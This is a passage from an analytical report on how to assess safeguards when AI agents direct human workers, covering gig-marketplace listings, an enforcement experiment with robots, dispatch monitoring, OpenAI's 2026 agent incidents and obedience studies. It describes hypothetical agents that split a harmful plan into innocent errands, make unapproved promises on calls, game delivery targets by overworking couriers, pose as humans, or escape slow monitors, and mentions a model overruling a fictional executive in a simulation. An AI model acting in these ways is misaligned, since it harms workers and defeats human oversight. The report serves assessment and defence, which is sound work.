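By the end of May there were more listings but still little evidence of finished work. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) covers 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman. Requesters had already cancelled 531 of them. Excluding promotional posts and offers of services, 779 listings asked somebody to do a task, and 378 of those called for physical action. Only 72, posted under 20 display names, carried a label linking the requester to an agent or bot. The labels come from users or the site, so they don't prove that an agent wrote the task. The study has no data on whether anyone carried out the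 requests.

RentAHuman is weak evidence that agents are directing people at scale, but good evidence of what requesters write when they can type anything. One requester wanted a person to stand in for somebody else at job interviews and in daily work, and required "discretion and confidentiality at all times", an instruction that a delivery form has no field for. Another task came from an account connected through software for AI agents, and asked for a particular item to reach a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Mehta and Deshkumar traced 99 of the 303 tasks to channels meant for software, but people can use those channels too, so they could not rule out that a human was behind such accounts.

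A site could try to restrict free text by screening it. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven rules, based mostly on keywords and on unusual combinations of price and number of workers. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 tasks, and only one of the 52 was harmless. But the researchers wrote the rules after reading and labelling the same tasks, so the rules would probably work less well on new ones.

YeckehZaare's results suggest that keywords can do much worse. His software searched the listings for demands that workers prove their identity, among other things, and caught 25 of the 241 listings in which human readers found such a demand. The two results don't contradict each other, because his software was looking for proof requirements rather than abuse. Crude scams tend to use similar words, but people can ask for identification in dozens of ways. An agent built on a language model can reword a task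 any number of times, so YeckehZaare's figure is the better guide to how well keyword rules would work against one.

### Agents that negotiate freight

In trucking, a narrow form and free conversation can exist side by side. A freight broker finds a truck for a shipper's load, traditionally by phone and email, and language-model agents now handle some of those conversations with drivers and trucking companies. What such a system may decide alone depends on the limits the broker builds into the booking software, not on whether it is called an agent.

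Suppose an agent offers a driver $1,800 to take a load from Dallas to Atlanta, and the driver asks for $2,100. If the booking software rejects any rate above $2,000, the agent cannot book the load at the driver's price. But the software doesn't limit what else the agent says on the call. The agent might promise payment for waiting time that the broker never approved, or press the driver to arrive by an hour that leaves no time for sleep, and the booking would still show an ordinary load at an acceptable rate.

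An assessor should ask what the agent can book and, separately, what it can say. The first answer should list the agent's limits: the highest rate, the trucking companies it may use, and whether it can move a pickup time without a person's approval. To answer the second question, the assessor needs recordings of calls, including those that did not lead to a booking.

### The robot-crew experiment

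The rate limit is a simple example of enforcement outside the agent, in which separate software that the agent cannot alter blocks any order that breaks a rule. The alternative is to tell the agent the rules and rely on it to follow them. *Physical Agentic AI* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, August 2026) compared the two approaches using an AI model that gave orders to robots.

In their first test, a simulated drone searched for a victim and a wheeled rover drove to where the drone had found them. A small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, read the request and planned the steps. The researchers ran 20 missions and planted a fault in 8 of them. A robot was unavailable in four, the destination was outside the permitted area in two, and in the other two the drone either missed the victim or sent a corrupted position. A second test used a humanoid robot that loads objects onto a four-legged one, with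 software standing in for both robots.

Each test had four versions. In the first, the model received no list of what the robots could do. In the second, it received that list, and in the third, it also received rules about the order of steps, such as not letting the four-legged robot leave before it was loaded. The fourth gave the model the same information as the third but added a separate program that checked every step and was the only part of the system that could send commands to the robots. The researchers counted false dispatches, which are invalid steps sent to a robot.

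| What the model received | Drone and rover | Humanoid and four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| No list of robot skills | 53% | 94% |
| List of skills | 23% | 29% |
| List of skills and rules | 23% | 26% |
| List of skills and rules, plus outside enforcement | 0% | 0% |

Information helped a great deal at first, because the model stopped inventing skills the robots did not have. Adding the rules to its instructions then made little or no difference to false dispatches, and only the separate program stopped them. To check that better planning wasn't the cause, Liu and colleagues also ran one set of plans from the second test with and without the program. The program reduced false dispatches from 9 of the 35 steps to none.

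In simulation, when the model had the rules but nothing enforced them, all eight faulty steps in the drone test were dispatched, and six set a robot moving. A rover sent to a destination outside the permitted area kept driving until the mission's five-minute limit ran out.

The model's mistakes also became harder to spot when it had more information. The researchers asked for a red cube to go to "the rooftop helipad", which was not among the known locations. Given only the list of skills, the model kept that destination, and a simple check against the list of locations would have caught the error. Given the full information, it changed the destination to "dropoff", a real location. That order looks valid to anyone who hasn't seen the request. The separate program rejected the order because it compared the destination with the user's request.

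The experiment used one small model, and a stronger one might make fewer mistakes. The researchers planted faults in 8 of 20 missions, so 23% is not an estimate of how often such a system would go wrong in ordinary use. The program had been written to detect the kinds of faults they planted, which makes the zero less surprising than it looks. With so few trials, the true rate in the drone test could be as high as 8%. Only two runs used real robots. These limits affect the comparison between the last two rows of the table less than they affect the individual percentages, because the model had the same rules in both rows.

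### From robots to people

Much of the checking program would work for couriers. Separate software can confirm that a courier is on shift, that the address is in the service area and that the drop-off matches the one the customer typed. It can also count orders by area, which can't be done by checking each order alone. In *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch*, a survey of drone dispatch, Han, Quan and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar division of work, in which the language model turns a person's request into structured tasks, an ordinary optimisation program still assigns them, and specialised software must guarantee that the plan is physically possible. This is a design proposal, not a test result, but it matches what Liu and colleagues found.

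The guarantee is much weaker with people. A robot in the experiment could perform only the skills on its list, and every command had to go through the checking program. A courier can understand any sentence and do most of what it describes, so a message typed into a text box could redirect them completely. A courier with a telephone can also receive orders that never go through the program.

The checking program also enforces only the rules that somebody has written. Liu and colleagues planted invalid steps, such as an order to an unavailable robot, but did not test a harmful plan made entirely of valid steps, like the 300 deliveries. Human couriers might compensate for this, since a courier could see the blocked road and turn back, while the rover drove on until its time ran out.

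### The two arrangements inside a company

For an agent inside the dispatch system, the order vocabulary is a safeguard as long as the agent cannot change it. An assessor should check who can add a task type, raise a limit or edit the list of service areas, and the agent's login should not have permission to do any of these. The text boxes should be replaced with menus or checked by a reviewer. The assessor should also try the limits on a test copy of the system by ordering a delivery outside the service area, assigning one to an off-shift courier, and then sending the 300 orders. Many systems that refuse the first two would probably accept the 300 orders.

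The form gives far less protection against an agent that uses it but also has open channels. DoorDash's reply to a business includes phone numbers for reaching the courier at pickup and at drop-off. An agent that can make calls could book an ordinary delivery, wait for a courier to accept, and then call them and ask for something else. The log would contain the valid order but not the request made by phone.

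The company can still put checks around the agent's other tools. It can route calls through a system that records them, block websites that accept tasks in free text, and refuse to pay a worker unless the payment matches a job in the dispatch system. The payment rule is probably the most useful, because nobody has to interpret what the agent said. An overall spending limit is a poor substitute. Mehta and Deshkumar found a median price of $25 per worker on RentAHuman. At that price, an agent with a company card, like the one at Andon Market, and $1,000 left to spend could offer 40 people a job that isn't on any order form.

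## Checking who watches and how fast they can stop it

The third argument against the comparison is that a dispatch company has an operations team, while an AI agent acting alone might have nobody watching it. The team can still stop a bad order that gets past the order form if they notice it in time. How much protection they give depends on what their alarms measure and how quickly they respond.

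### What operations teams watch

Companies mostly watch for signs that something is stopping customers from buying. In an interview with QCon San Francisco (2017), a software conference, Franziska Bell, who led a group of data scientists at Uber, said her team looked for faults such as people being unable to sign in or take a trip. Shah and Hamrah explain in a talk that Uber monitors trips as well as its computers because every program can be running properly while riders in some city can't get a car.

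Much of the motive for monitoring is financial. Uber permanently loses trips when its app fails, according to Pasqua and Chen in *Detecting time series anomalies at Uber scale with recurrent neural networks*. In their slides, they credit automated alerts with saving about $8 million in a year.

Operations staff also have more specialised tools. Uber's *Automating Merchant Live Monitoring with Real-Time Analytics* (2021) describes a data platform on which they build their own live monitors, in this case for individual merchants. Uber's *uVitals* (2023) describes a system that can detect a problem at one airport or with one bank in a small city. Fraud teams have software, described in Uber's *Project RADAR* (2022), that looks for unusual rises in unpaid trips and disputed card charges.

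These publications cover sales, payments and whether the app works. The companies may well track crashes and injuries elsewhere, but an assessor would have to ask them for those records.

### How an alarm works

The simplest alarm is a fixed limit. *Identifying Outages with Argos, Uber Engineering’s Real-Time Monitoring and Root-Cause Exploration Tool* (Bell, 2015) reports that fixed limits did not suit Uber's business, which peaked on Saturday nights and grew by about 20% a month. Loose limits let faults continue for long periods, while tight ones produced hundreds of false alarms a day, so engineers learned to ignore the real ones.

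Argos recalculates its limits every hour, using about 730 past data points to forecast the next hour. If a figure falls outside its limits, a second program compares several streams of data and estimates whether the cause is an outage or something else, such as heavy demand. Only an outage should wake an engineer. Demand for rides rose 300% when a thunderstorm hit Chicago in June 2015, and Bell treats such a surge as one the alarm must ignore. She reports that nine out of ten alerts pointed to a real outage.

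DoorDash has published the rule behind its fraud alarm. Dave Press (2025), in *Building an anomaly detection platform at DoorDash to catch fraud trends early*, explains that software calculates a score for each figure once a day:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is today's value, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation (the typical day-to-day variation) over a 21-day baseline that ended about a week ago. The software raises an alarm if z is above 6 and the increase in money or number of cases is large enough to matter to the business.

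Suppose refund claims at a restaurant chain average 2% of sales, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. If they jump to 5.5% today, z is 7, which passes the first test. But if the extra claims total $300 and the operations team has set a $1,000 minimum, no one is alerted.

The real system flags several thousand customer and courier groupings a day, and software combines the overlapping ones into 20 to 60 cases for staff to investigate. Press reports that the average time to detect a new fraud trend fell from more than 100 days to less than three. These are the company's own figures, but the earlier one gives an idea of how long a harmful pattern could last at a well-run dispatch company with no alarm for it. The engineers tuned the system on frauds that staff had already found, so its success is little evidence that it would catch kinds of harm nobody has thought to look for.

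### What staff can do

At Uber, fraud analysts review the blocking rules that RADAR proposes before they take effect, because a small mistake could affect thousands of users. In bad weather, DoorDash's staff can warn couriers, limit an area to customer pick-up or suspend deliveries there. DoorDash (2026) reports that it used this procedure in more than 500 American locations in 2024. In February 2026, it shut down its whole New York City service before a blizzard, ahead of the city's travel ban (Fox Business, *Grubhub, DoorDash shut down NYC operations as city enforces travel ban*, 2026).

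DoorDash bases these decisions partly on live weather data and advice from local authorities, so it doesn't have to wait for deliveries to start failing. But the same storm can justify opposite responses. When too few couriers are working, DoorDash may add a fee that goes entirely to couriers, to draw more of them out. It says it uses the fee to balance supply and demand, and suspends service when the roads are unsafe, so a person or a rule has to decide which response a storm calls for.

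### Uber's prices during the Sydney siege

Uber faced a similar choice on 15 December 2014, when a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney. As people hurried to leave the area, Uber's software applied surge pricing, which automatically raises fares when requests outnumber available cars. The minimum fare near the siege reached A$100, about four times the normal level, according to *Uber in trouble after price increases during Sydney siege* in The Irish Times.

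| Sydney time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9.44 am | The siege begins |
| Later that morning | The software raises fares as demand grows |
| About 1.35 pm | Uber defends the higher fares on Twitter |
| About 2.42 pm | Uber announces free rides out of the centre |

The two afternoon times come from the ID numbers of the tweets in The Next Web's *Uber offers free rides out of Sydney CBD following hostage situation* (2014), since Twitter's ID numbers encode when a tweet was posted. The times fit the one-hour gap that The Irish Times reported. If surge pricing began before noon, as Uber's later account indicates, riders faced it for at least two hours and 40 minutes.

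The software was working as its engineers had designed it. Higher fares bring out more drivers, who can take more people away from danger. Uber had launched Argos about a month earlier, but a rush for cars is the kind of event Bell said an outage alarm should ignore.

Staff evidently knew about the fares by 1.35 pm, because they were defending them in public. The delay over the next hour was therefore in deciding what to do. In its first tweet, Uber argued that higher fares would encourage more drivers to come online, the same reasoning the engineers had built into the software. People who share a system's objective can watch it closely and see nothing to correct. Uber changed course after a flurry of outside criticism.

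In *An Apology* (Curran, 2014), Uber's Sydney team admitted that not stopping surge pricing at once "was the wrong decision". The team may have had no rule to follow. Uber already had a policy of capping prices during emergencies in the United States, but CNNMoney (2014) could not establish whether it had one elsewhere.

When Uber reversed its surge pricing, it made rides free for passengers and refunded earlier surge charges, but it kept the higher rates for drivers "to encourage drivers to get into the CBD", the central business district, according to a tweet quoted in The Register's *Uber surge pricing kicks in during Sydney siege* (2014). Drivers therefore still had an incentive to go to an area that the authorities had asked people to avoid. That may have been right, since somebody had to fetch the people who were leaving, but public anger over passengers' bills was a poor test of whether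 drivers would be safe there.

Uber later improved its procedures. In a statement about an agreement with New South Wales, Uber said it had monitored public transport around the clock for several years and had ways to limit surge pricing during major incidents. Under the agreement, its security team also receives live updates from the state's transport control centre. Elsewhere, people still had to step in after prices rose. During the London Bridge attack of June 2017, Uber suspended surge pricing at about 10.50 pm, nearly an hour after the attack began (Fortune, 2017). After a shooting on the Brooklyn subway in 2022, Uber turned off surge pricing and refunded riders following complaints, according to City A.M.'s *Uber and Lyft U-turn following New York shooting surge charge*.

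### How many orders go out before a stop

The cost of a delay depends on how fast the system sends orders. If r is the number of orders per minute, d the detection delay (the time before someone able to stop the system notices the harm) and s the time needed to stop it, then

orders issued = r × (d + s)

Suppose a city's dispatch system sends 40 orders a minute. If staff notice a fault after 15 minutes and take 5 minutes to stop the system, it sends 40 × 20 = 800 orders. If the usual figures look normal and the fault comes to light only when a courier complains three days later, the system has sent 172,800 orders before anyone begins to stop it. Halving the stopping time would prevent 100 orders in either case, which makes almost no difference when a fault goes unnoticed for days.

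The formula should also include time spent deciding. At this rate, a 67-minute delay, roughly the gap between Uber's two tweets, would add 2,680 orders.

If one in 500 of these orders sends a courier somewhere dangerous, the fast stop exposes one or two couriers and the slow one exposes about 346. But stopping new orders doesn't recall couriers who are already on their way. If a delivery takes half an hour, all 800 couriers sent out before the fast stop could still be on the road, so staff also need a way to tell them to turn back.

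A company can limit the damage by lowering r while the system is new. If an AI agent handles only 2 of the 40 orders a minute and a problem goes unnoticed for three days, the agent will have handled 8,640 orders in that time. Lowering r slows the launch, but the company doesn't need to predict what will go wrong.

### Harm that looks like good business

An alarm built to detect lost sales may not go off when an agent meets its targets by harmful means. Suppose a company tells an agent inside its dispatch system to reduce late deliveries. The agent starts giving the long trips at the end of a shift to couriers who almost never decline an offer. A courier who has been riding for 11 hours gets another trip across the city. The operations team's screens show an excellent week because fewer customers wait and fewer ask for refunds.

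Ordinary dispatch software could learn the same habit if engineers let it use each courier's past acceptances. An agent has more ways to develop the habit, because it can work out new methods and, if it has open channels, persuade couriers to accept them. This would also make it harder for the engineers who choose the alarms to list in advance what to measure.

A harmful change can also be too gradual to trigger an alarm. The restaurant chain's refund claims scored 7 when they jumped from 2% to 5.5%. If they had instead risen by an eighth of a percentage point each day, they would have reached 5.5% after 28 days. By then the baseline would include much of the increase, which would raise both its average and its apparent normal variation. Ignoring random fluctuations, the score would peak at about 2.8, well below 6.

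This is a calculation from DoorDash's published rule, which the company designed for fraud that grows over days or weeks. DoorDash may have other checks for slow changes. A comparison with a fixed date, such as the week before the agent took over, would catch this change.

Companies also reduce false alarms in ways that can hide real harm. When Uber monitored bookings in 2,000 cities with uVitals, it received 232 alerts in ten days and judged only 11 to be genuine. Most of the noise came from places with little traffic, so engineers filtered the alerts by city size. Uber said the discarded alerts seemed legitimate but "weren’t actionable by the business". This filtering is sensible for bookings, but it could also hide an agent's bad treatment of couriers in one small town.

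The operations team therefore needs figures that can get worse while business improves. It could track hours since each courier's last break, reports of unsafe addresses, and jobs that couriers abandon after arriving. At Andon Market, an alarm on sales would not have revealed that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy. Couriers can also supply information that the app lacks. DoorDash has begun surveying them in the app when deciding whether to reopen an area after bad weather, and the same questions would be useful on ordinary days.

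### The reviewers' workload

At 40 orders a minute, the agent sends 57,600 a day, far too many for people to check one by one. If software flags 0.5% of them, reviewers get 288 orders a day, which take 9.6 hours to check at two minutes each.

That is more than one person can do in an eight-hour shift. One reviewer would finish 240 and leave 48, and after five days the backlog would equal a full day's work. Two reviewers could review them all, but if both work in the daytime, an order flagged at midnight waits until morning. By then the courier has delivered it, unless the software holds flagged orders, in which case the food goes cold.

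The reviewers would also see mostly harmless orders. Suppose 20 of the day's 57,600 orders are dangerous and the software flags half of them. Reviewers then find 10 dangerous orders among 288, or about one in 29, and another 10 go out unread. Uber's ratio for bookings was similar, since 11 of 232 alerts were genuine. Uber warns in its account of RADAR that too many irrelevant alerts leave people unable to respond.

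Reviewers can be inattentive even when they have enough time. Someone who has approved 28 harmless orders in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking "automation bias", and reviewers may be especially prone to it when the agent gives a plausible explanation beside each order. A company policy or law that requires human approval of certain orders doesn't ensure that the human reads them properly.

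Flagging more orders would not solve this, because flagging 5% would create 2,880 reviews a day, enough to fill 12 eight-hour shifts. Human review is better reserved for decisions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as adding a task type or sending couriers into an area under an emergency warning, with separate software enforcing the routine limits.

### Detection delays in the 2026 incidents

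Two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 give some idea of how long an AI developer can take to notice what its own agents have done. One involved a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the other Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| The agents acted | 19 June, Australian time | 11–13 July |
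| OpenAI identified the incident | By 12 August | 20 July |
| Those affected learned of it | OpenAI emailed on 10 September, and staff saw the email on 11 September | Hugging Face disclosed the attack itself on 16 July |

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports the Medicare dates from government documents. OpenAI took up to 54 days to identify the incident and another 29 to report it by email. The email then sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, checked once a day. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, the date in the United States at the time. OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

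OpenAI identified the Hugging Face incident much sooner, but by then Hugging Face had already announced the attack. The dates for that case come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

A dispatch fault that lasted 54 days at 40 orders a minute would produce about 3.1 million orders. This only illustrates the effect of the same delay in a system that issues orders continuously, since the Medicare agent was doing research for an internal test, not dispatching anyone.

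These 54 days are better compared with the time DoorDash took to detect fraud trends, which were also hidden in ordinary activity. Before the new alarms, that took more than 100 days on average. Comparing them with Uber's five hours in Sydney would be unfair, because the siege was on television and every rider could see the fare. Having an operations team did not make corporate dispatch quick at finding hidden problems. DoorDash became quicker after it decided what to look for and built software to find it, which a company running an agent could also do.

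The Medicare case also involved a delay that the exposure formula omits. The affected agency found out a month after the developer did. In dispatch, couriers could keep following a bad instruction during such a delay.

### What fuller logs can do

Supporters of AI agents can reply that an agent's actions are easier to review than a human dispatcher's. A dispatcher's phone call to a driver may leave no record except its length. A company can save every message an agent sends, every program it uses and the information it had at the time. OpenAI found the Medicare incident in a later review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age.

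Such a log is most useful once somebody knows what to search for. In the example of the three-day fault, after one courier complained about a flooded underpass, staff could search the log for every other order routed through it and warn the couriers still heading there. The log also helps engineers find the cause, since they can replay the situation and see whether the agent makes the same choice.

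But a log shortens the detection delay only if a person or program reads it soon enough. The record of the Medicare act presumably existed in June, but OpenAI didn't identify the incident until August. Even a complete log can lack the important fact. It might include the address, the route and the pay, but not the water in the underpass.

Another AI system could read the log as it grows. Press writes that DoorDash is looking into an agent that would review unusual trends and decide whether they are fraudulent. An agent could read all 288 flagged orders within minutes, at any hour. If the reviewing agent runs on the same language model as the dispatching agent, it may accept the same bad reason for an order. The company can test for this by mixing the real orders with harmful ones that are blocked from reaching couriers, and counting how many of the harmful ones the reviewer catches. The same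 test works on human reviewers and gives them a reason to keep reading.

### Timing a stop

An assessor can measure much of this with a drill. The company plants a harmless fault on a quiet night without telling the staff on duty, and the assessor records when the staff notice, when they decide to act, when the last order goes out and when the last courier gets the message to turn back. The fault should leave sales unchanged or improve them, because a drill in which the app crashes tests only the alarms that companies already have good reason to maintain.

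When an agent runs inside the dispatch system, staff can still use the existing tools to suspend an area or return to the old software without the agent's cooperation. The assessor should confirm that the agent can't change the alarm thresholds or delete its own log.

An agent with open channels is harder to stop. Staff have to block its phone, email, payment card and accounts on other sites as well as its access to the dispatch system, and the drill should time each step. Even then, the people it has hired will carry on with their jobs. If it has given instructions to ten drivers by phone, somebody has to find their numbers and call them.

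If an impersonator gives the order, the operations team may have nothing to switch off. The dispatch system is running normally, and the false order either exists only in a phone call or text message, or looks genuine in the log because the impersonator is using an employee's login. The first visible sign might be a courier going the wrong way on the map, which also happens when a road is closed. The team can ask that courier why, or warn everyone in the area, but the courier then has to decide which of two messages from "the company" to believe.

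## Checking whether workers would refuse

A courier standing in front of a flooded underpass can decide not to go through, whatever the software or the operations team has missed.

A right to refuse doesn't help if workers rarely use it. Workers are likely to refuse a harmful order only if they see that it is harmful, can afford to decline it, and have someone to ask when they are unsure. Nobody appears to have tested all three conditions on couriers. The best-known evidence comes from hospitals, where researchers telephoned nurses and told them to give an overdose.

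### Overdoses ordered by telephone

The psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published the first of these studies in 1966. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a researcher calling himself Dr Smith rang 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital. None of them had met him. He asked each nurse to find a drug called Astroten and give a patient 20 mg, although the label gave a daily maximum of 10 mg. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes. The drug was a harmless placebo, and a hidden observer stopped the nurses before any patient received it.

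Twenty-one of the 22 nurses went to give the dose. They had good reason to refuse, since hospital rules did not allow telephone orders and Astroten was not on the ward's stock list. In interviews afterwards, about half of the 21 said they had not noticed the overdose. The others had assumed a doctor's dose must be safe. The nurses also said doctors often gave orders by phone and became seriously annoyed when a nurse refused.

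Rank and Jacobson tried a different version in 1977 and got nearly the opposite result. Their caller used the name of a real doctor whom the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, and the nurses could consult colleagues. Only 2 of 18 prepared to give the overdose. Both samples are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of obedience is above 77% in the first study and below 35% in the second.

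The cause of the drop is less clear. JoVE, a publisher of scientific videos, credits the chance to discuss the decision with others. Simply Psychology points out that Rank and Jacobson changed three things at once, so their result can't show which one mattered. A familiar doctor's name should, if anything, have made the order more convincing. The drop could have come from using a familiar drug, which let nurses recognise the danger, from letting them ask colleagues, or from both.

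Having colleagues present does not always help workers refuse a wrong order. In a 2020 simulation that Simply Psychology also describes, an actor playing a senior doctor gave an incorrect drug order to 48 pediatric resuscitation teams, each with several professionals in the room. Of these, 24 followed it. Members of the teams that obeyed tended to be worse at challenging one another.

Responsibility may also matter. Dr Smith had promised to sign the form himself. Most of the health students in *A multi-method exploratory study of health professional students’ experiences with compliance behaviours* said they had obeyed an authority because they did not expect to be personally responsible. In a 1995 study by Krackow and Blass, cited by JoVE, nurses who refused orders felt more personally responsible than those who complied. An AI agent that can write freely to workers could tell them all that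 the company has approved the job and accepts the risk, even if nobody at the company has agreed to either.

Neither percentage can safely be applied to couriers. Unlike nurses, they have no medical hierarchy above them, but they also have less training in spotting a bad order. The comparison is still useful because it shows how far obedience can fall when the person receiving the order can recognise the danger and talk to somebody about it.

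### Seeing the harm

An order to drive down a flooded road is like the order to give an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew, because the courier can easily see what is wrong. An order to deliver a sealed bag to an unfamiliar address is more like the order to give Astroten, a drug the nurses didn't know, because the courier can't easily tell whether anything is wrong.

People often refuse when an instruction is openly wrong. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* describes experiments in which participants gave instructions to either another person or a language model. When told to cheat fully, the human agents were much more likely than the models to refuse and act honestly, even though they would have earned more by complying. Requests for partial cheating produced less consistent behaviour, possibly because they were more ambiguous.

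Workers may also go along with a harm they recognise if it seems slight. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, an experimenter ordered participants to give another person electric shocks. Some who obeyed said the pain was tolerable because the researchers had set the shocks according to the participant's own pain threshold. A courier might reason the same way about leaving one parcel across a neighbour's doorway, without knowing that 39 other couriers are doing the same.

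An agent can make harm nearly impossible to see by splitting a project into ordinary errands. Suppose a landlord tells an agent to empty a flat before a sale, and an elderly tenant still lives there in January. The agent hires one worker to collect two electric heaters "for repair", a second to close a valve in the basement, and a third to take a delivery of heating oil to another address. The tenant now has no heat. Any of the three workers might have refused if they had known the plan, but each job seemed normal to the person doing it.

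Suppose each of these workers has a 5% chance of suspecting something and refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is then

1 − 0.95³ = 14%

By comparison, a single worker who received the whole plan might refuse nine times out of ten. The figures are invented, but the gap comes from how little of the plan each worker knows, so hiring more conscientious people would close only part of it.

The agent doesn't need to intend any of this. It may divide the work just because three short errands are cheaper than one long job, and marketplaces that accept free-text tasks let it describe each errand separately. A malicious person can use the same method deliberately. In Ohio, a man shot and killed an Uber driver who had accepted what looked like an ordinary parcel pickup.

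A human dispatcher who arranged the heaters, the valve and the oil would have to know about all three jobs, and might refuse to book them. If an agent does the booking, refusal depends on the language model. The models in the delegation experiments overwhelmingly complied with requests for full cheating. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which newer models have since overtaken, behaved the same way. Other models might object, as Claude did when it overruled a fictional chief executive in Anthropic's simulation. A company could test this by giving its agent the landlord's instruction and checking which errands it books.

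### Affording to decline

Gig workers told Human Rights Watch that they spent 30% to 50% of their working hours waiting for orders without pay. This helps explain why some feel pushed by the app into accepting unsafe jobs.

If a typical job takes half an hour, those shares imply an average wait of 13 to 30 minutes between jobs. A courier who turns down a job gives up the fee and may also face another unpaid wait, which will be longer on a quiet night.

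Low pay also makes a small bonus persuasive. Human Rights Watch cites a March 2026 survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, who worked an average of 63 hours a week and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. At that rate, €20 is more than five hours' earnings. An agent that can message workers and use a company card could offer that €20 as soon as somebody hesitates.

Couriers have a reason to refuse work that endangers them, because those Human Rights Watch interviewed said they had no sick pay or other income while they recovered from injuries. Yet some accepted dangerous work anyway. Self-interest is even less likely to make a courier refuse an order that endangers only somebody else, like the landlord's errands.

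These surveys don't show how often couriers accept dangerous orders or how much more often they would refuse if better paid. They come partly from organisations campaigning for stronger labour protection, and people with serious complaints may be more willing to talk. Still, they make it hard to argue that couriers can refuse orders without consequences just because the app lets them tap "decline".

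Couriers would lose less by refusing unsafe jobs if the company guaranteed that these refusals would not affect their ratings or bonuses, and paid them for the time until the next offer. An assessor should check whether this happens in practice, for example by comparing the earnings of couriers who reported an unsafe address with those of similar couriers who did not.

### Someone to ask

In the overdose study, the caller was the nurse's most immediate source of reassurance, and he had every reason to confirm his own order. A courier who questions an agent's order by replying to the agent is in a similar position. The agent may answer immediately and in detail, at any hour, but it has already decided that the job should go ahead. A useful second opinion has to come from someone who can see the order and cancel it without the agent's agreement.

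Hospitals have tried to make such opinions standard practice. *A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses* reports that nurses usually double-check doctors' orders, often in pairs, but that on busy wards they sometimes skip the check and rely on routine. Couriers usually work alone and are busy for much of the day.

App companies also employ few people compared with the number they dispatch. *Horrible bosses* (Donoghue and Vieira, 2022) reported that Uber had 22,800 employees and 3.5 million drivers, or about 154 drivers per employee. Most of those employees presumably did not answer drivers' questions. Donoghue and Vieira had also studied couriers for Amazon Flex, Amazon's app-based delivery service, and found them exasperated that its algorithm could not accept human appeals.

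A language model could improve on that, since it can at least understand an appeal. If a courier writes that the stairs are on fire, a competent agent should cancel the delivery and call for help, whereas an older system might record only that the parcel is late. But the agent may also be good at talking the courier out of a sensible refusal.

Reaching a person does not guarantee a safe answer either. In December 2021, during a tornado emergency in Illinois, a human dispatcher reportedly told an Amazon delivery driver to keep working. One incident does not show how often dispatchers do this. But a dispatcher whose job is to get parcels delivered may have the same objective as the software, as Uber's staff did during the Sydney siege. The driver needs to reach someone who has the authority to stop work and no delivery target to meet.

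### When the supervisor is an AI

People may be more suspicious of a bad order if they know it comes from an AI. Lanz, Briker and Gerpott tested this in four online experiments with 1,701 participants in total. In the first, participants played a personnel officer who had to propose a pay cut of up to $5,000 for a single parent earning $38,500. Their supervisor, who also controlled their promotion, then told them to cut $4,151 on the grounds that single parents tend to miss more work. Half the participants had a human supervisor named Alex Davie, and the others had an AI program named CompNet.

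The researchers measured how far each participant moved towards the supervisor's figure:

adherence = (final choice − first choice) / (instruction − first choice)

A score of 0 means the participant ignored the instruction, and 1 means they followed it completely. Someone who first proposed a $1,000 cut and had a score of 0.31, the average under the human supervisor, would raise the cut to about $1,977. With the AI group's average of 0.24, they would raise it to about $1,756.

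| Experiment | Participants | Adherence to human | Adherence to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction to cut pay | 491 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Spoken instruction, two kinds of AI | 443 | 0.37 | 0.27 for both |
| Spoken instruction, two kinds of human | 447 | 0.42 if thoughtful and caring, 0.26 if not | 0.27 |
| Instruction to give a partner a low bonus | 320 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

In the last experiment, participants believed that a real partner would lose money if they followed the instruction. The supervisor told them to recommend a bonus of 8 cents, when the average was 50 cents, because the partner was the single parent of a young child. (The researchers had invented the partner's profile, and they paid everyone the full bonus afterwards.)

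Participants obeyed an ordinary human supervisor more closely than an AI supervisor, by between 0.24 and 0.29 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen participant with the human supervisor would have obeyed more closely than a randomly chosen participant with the AI about 57% or 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Even the participants with an AI supervisor moved about a quarter of the way towards an instruction that discriminated against a single parent.

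The effect is therefore real in these experiments, but it would be a weak safeguard by itself. Participants earned about a dollar, their own jobs were not at risk, and they dealt with one kind of wrongdoing once. They may also have assumed a human supervisor knew something private about the employee, much as the nurses assumed the doctor knew about the drug. Lanz, Briker and Gerpott note that aversion to AI might fade with repeated contact. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments with drivers or couriers, who have taken orders from software for years.

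### An agent that conceals what it is

The second experiment gives some idea of the effect of disclosure. One of its AI supervisors had a mechanical voice and was described as having no emotions. The other had a human name and a human-sounding voice, and was described as able to feel. Participants knew that both were AIs and followed them equally, with an average of 0.27. The human-sounding voice did not make up for participants' knowledge that the supervisor was an AI.

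If an agent conceals that it is an AI, workers will presumably treat its orders like a human's. The last experiment comes close to testing this directly. The chat messages from "Alex Davie" appear to have been prewritten text with the participant's own figures inserted, so participants in the human group were probably obeying software they took for a person. They followed it more closely than the other group followed an openly artificial supervisor.

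How much an agent gains by posing as a human may depend on the kind of person it imitates. In the third experiment, participants followed a human supervisor with little empathy or foresight no more than they followed the AI. A curt text from "dispatch" might therefore get no more obedience than a message from an agent that admits it is an AI. But a language model can easily write like a considerate manager, asking about a courier's children and thanking the courier for staying late.

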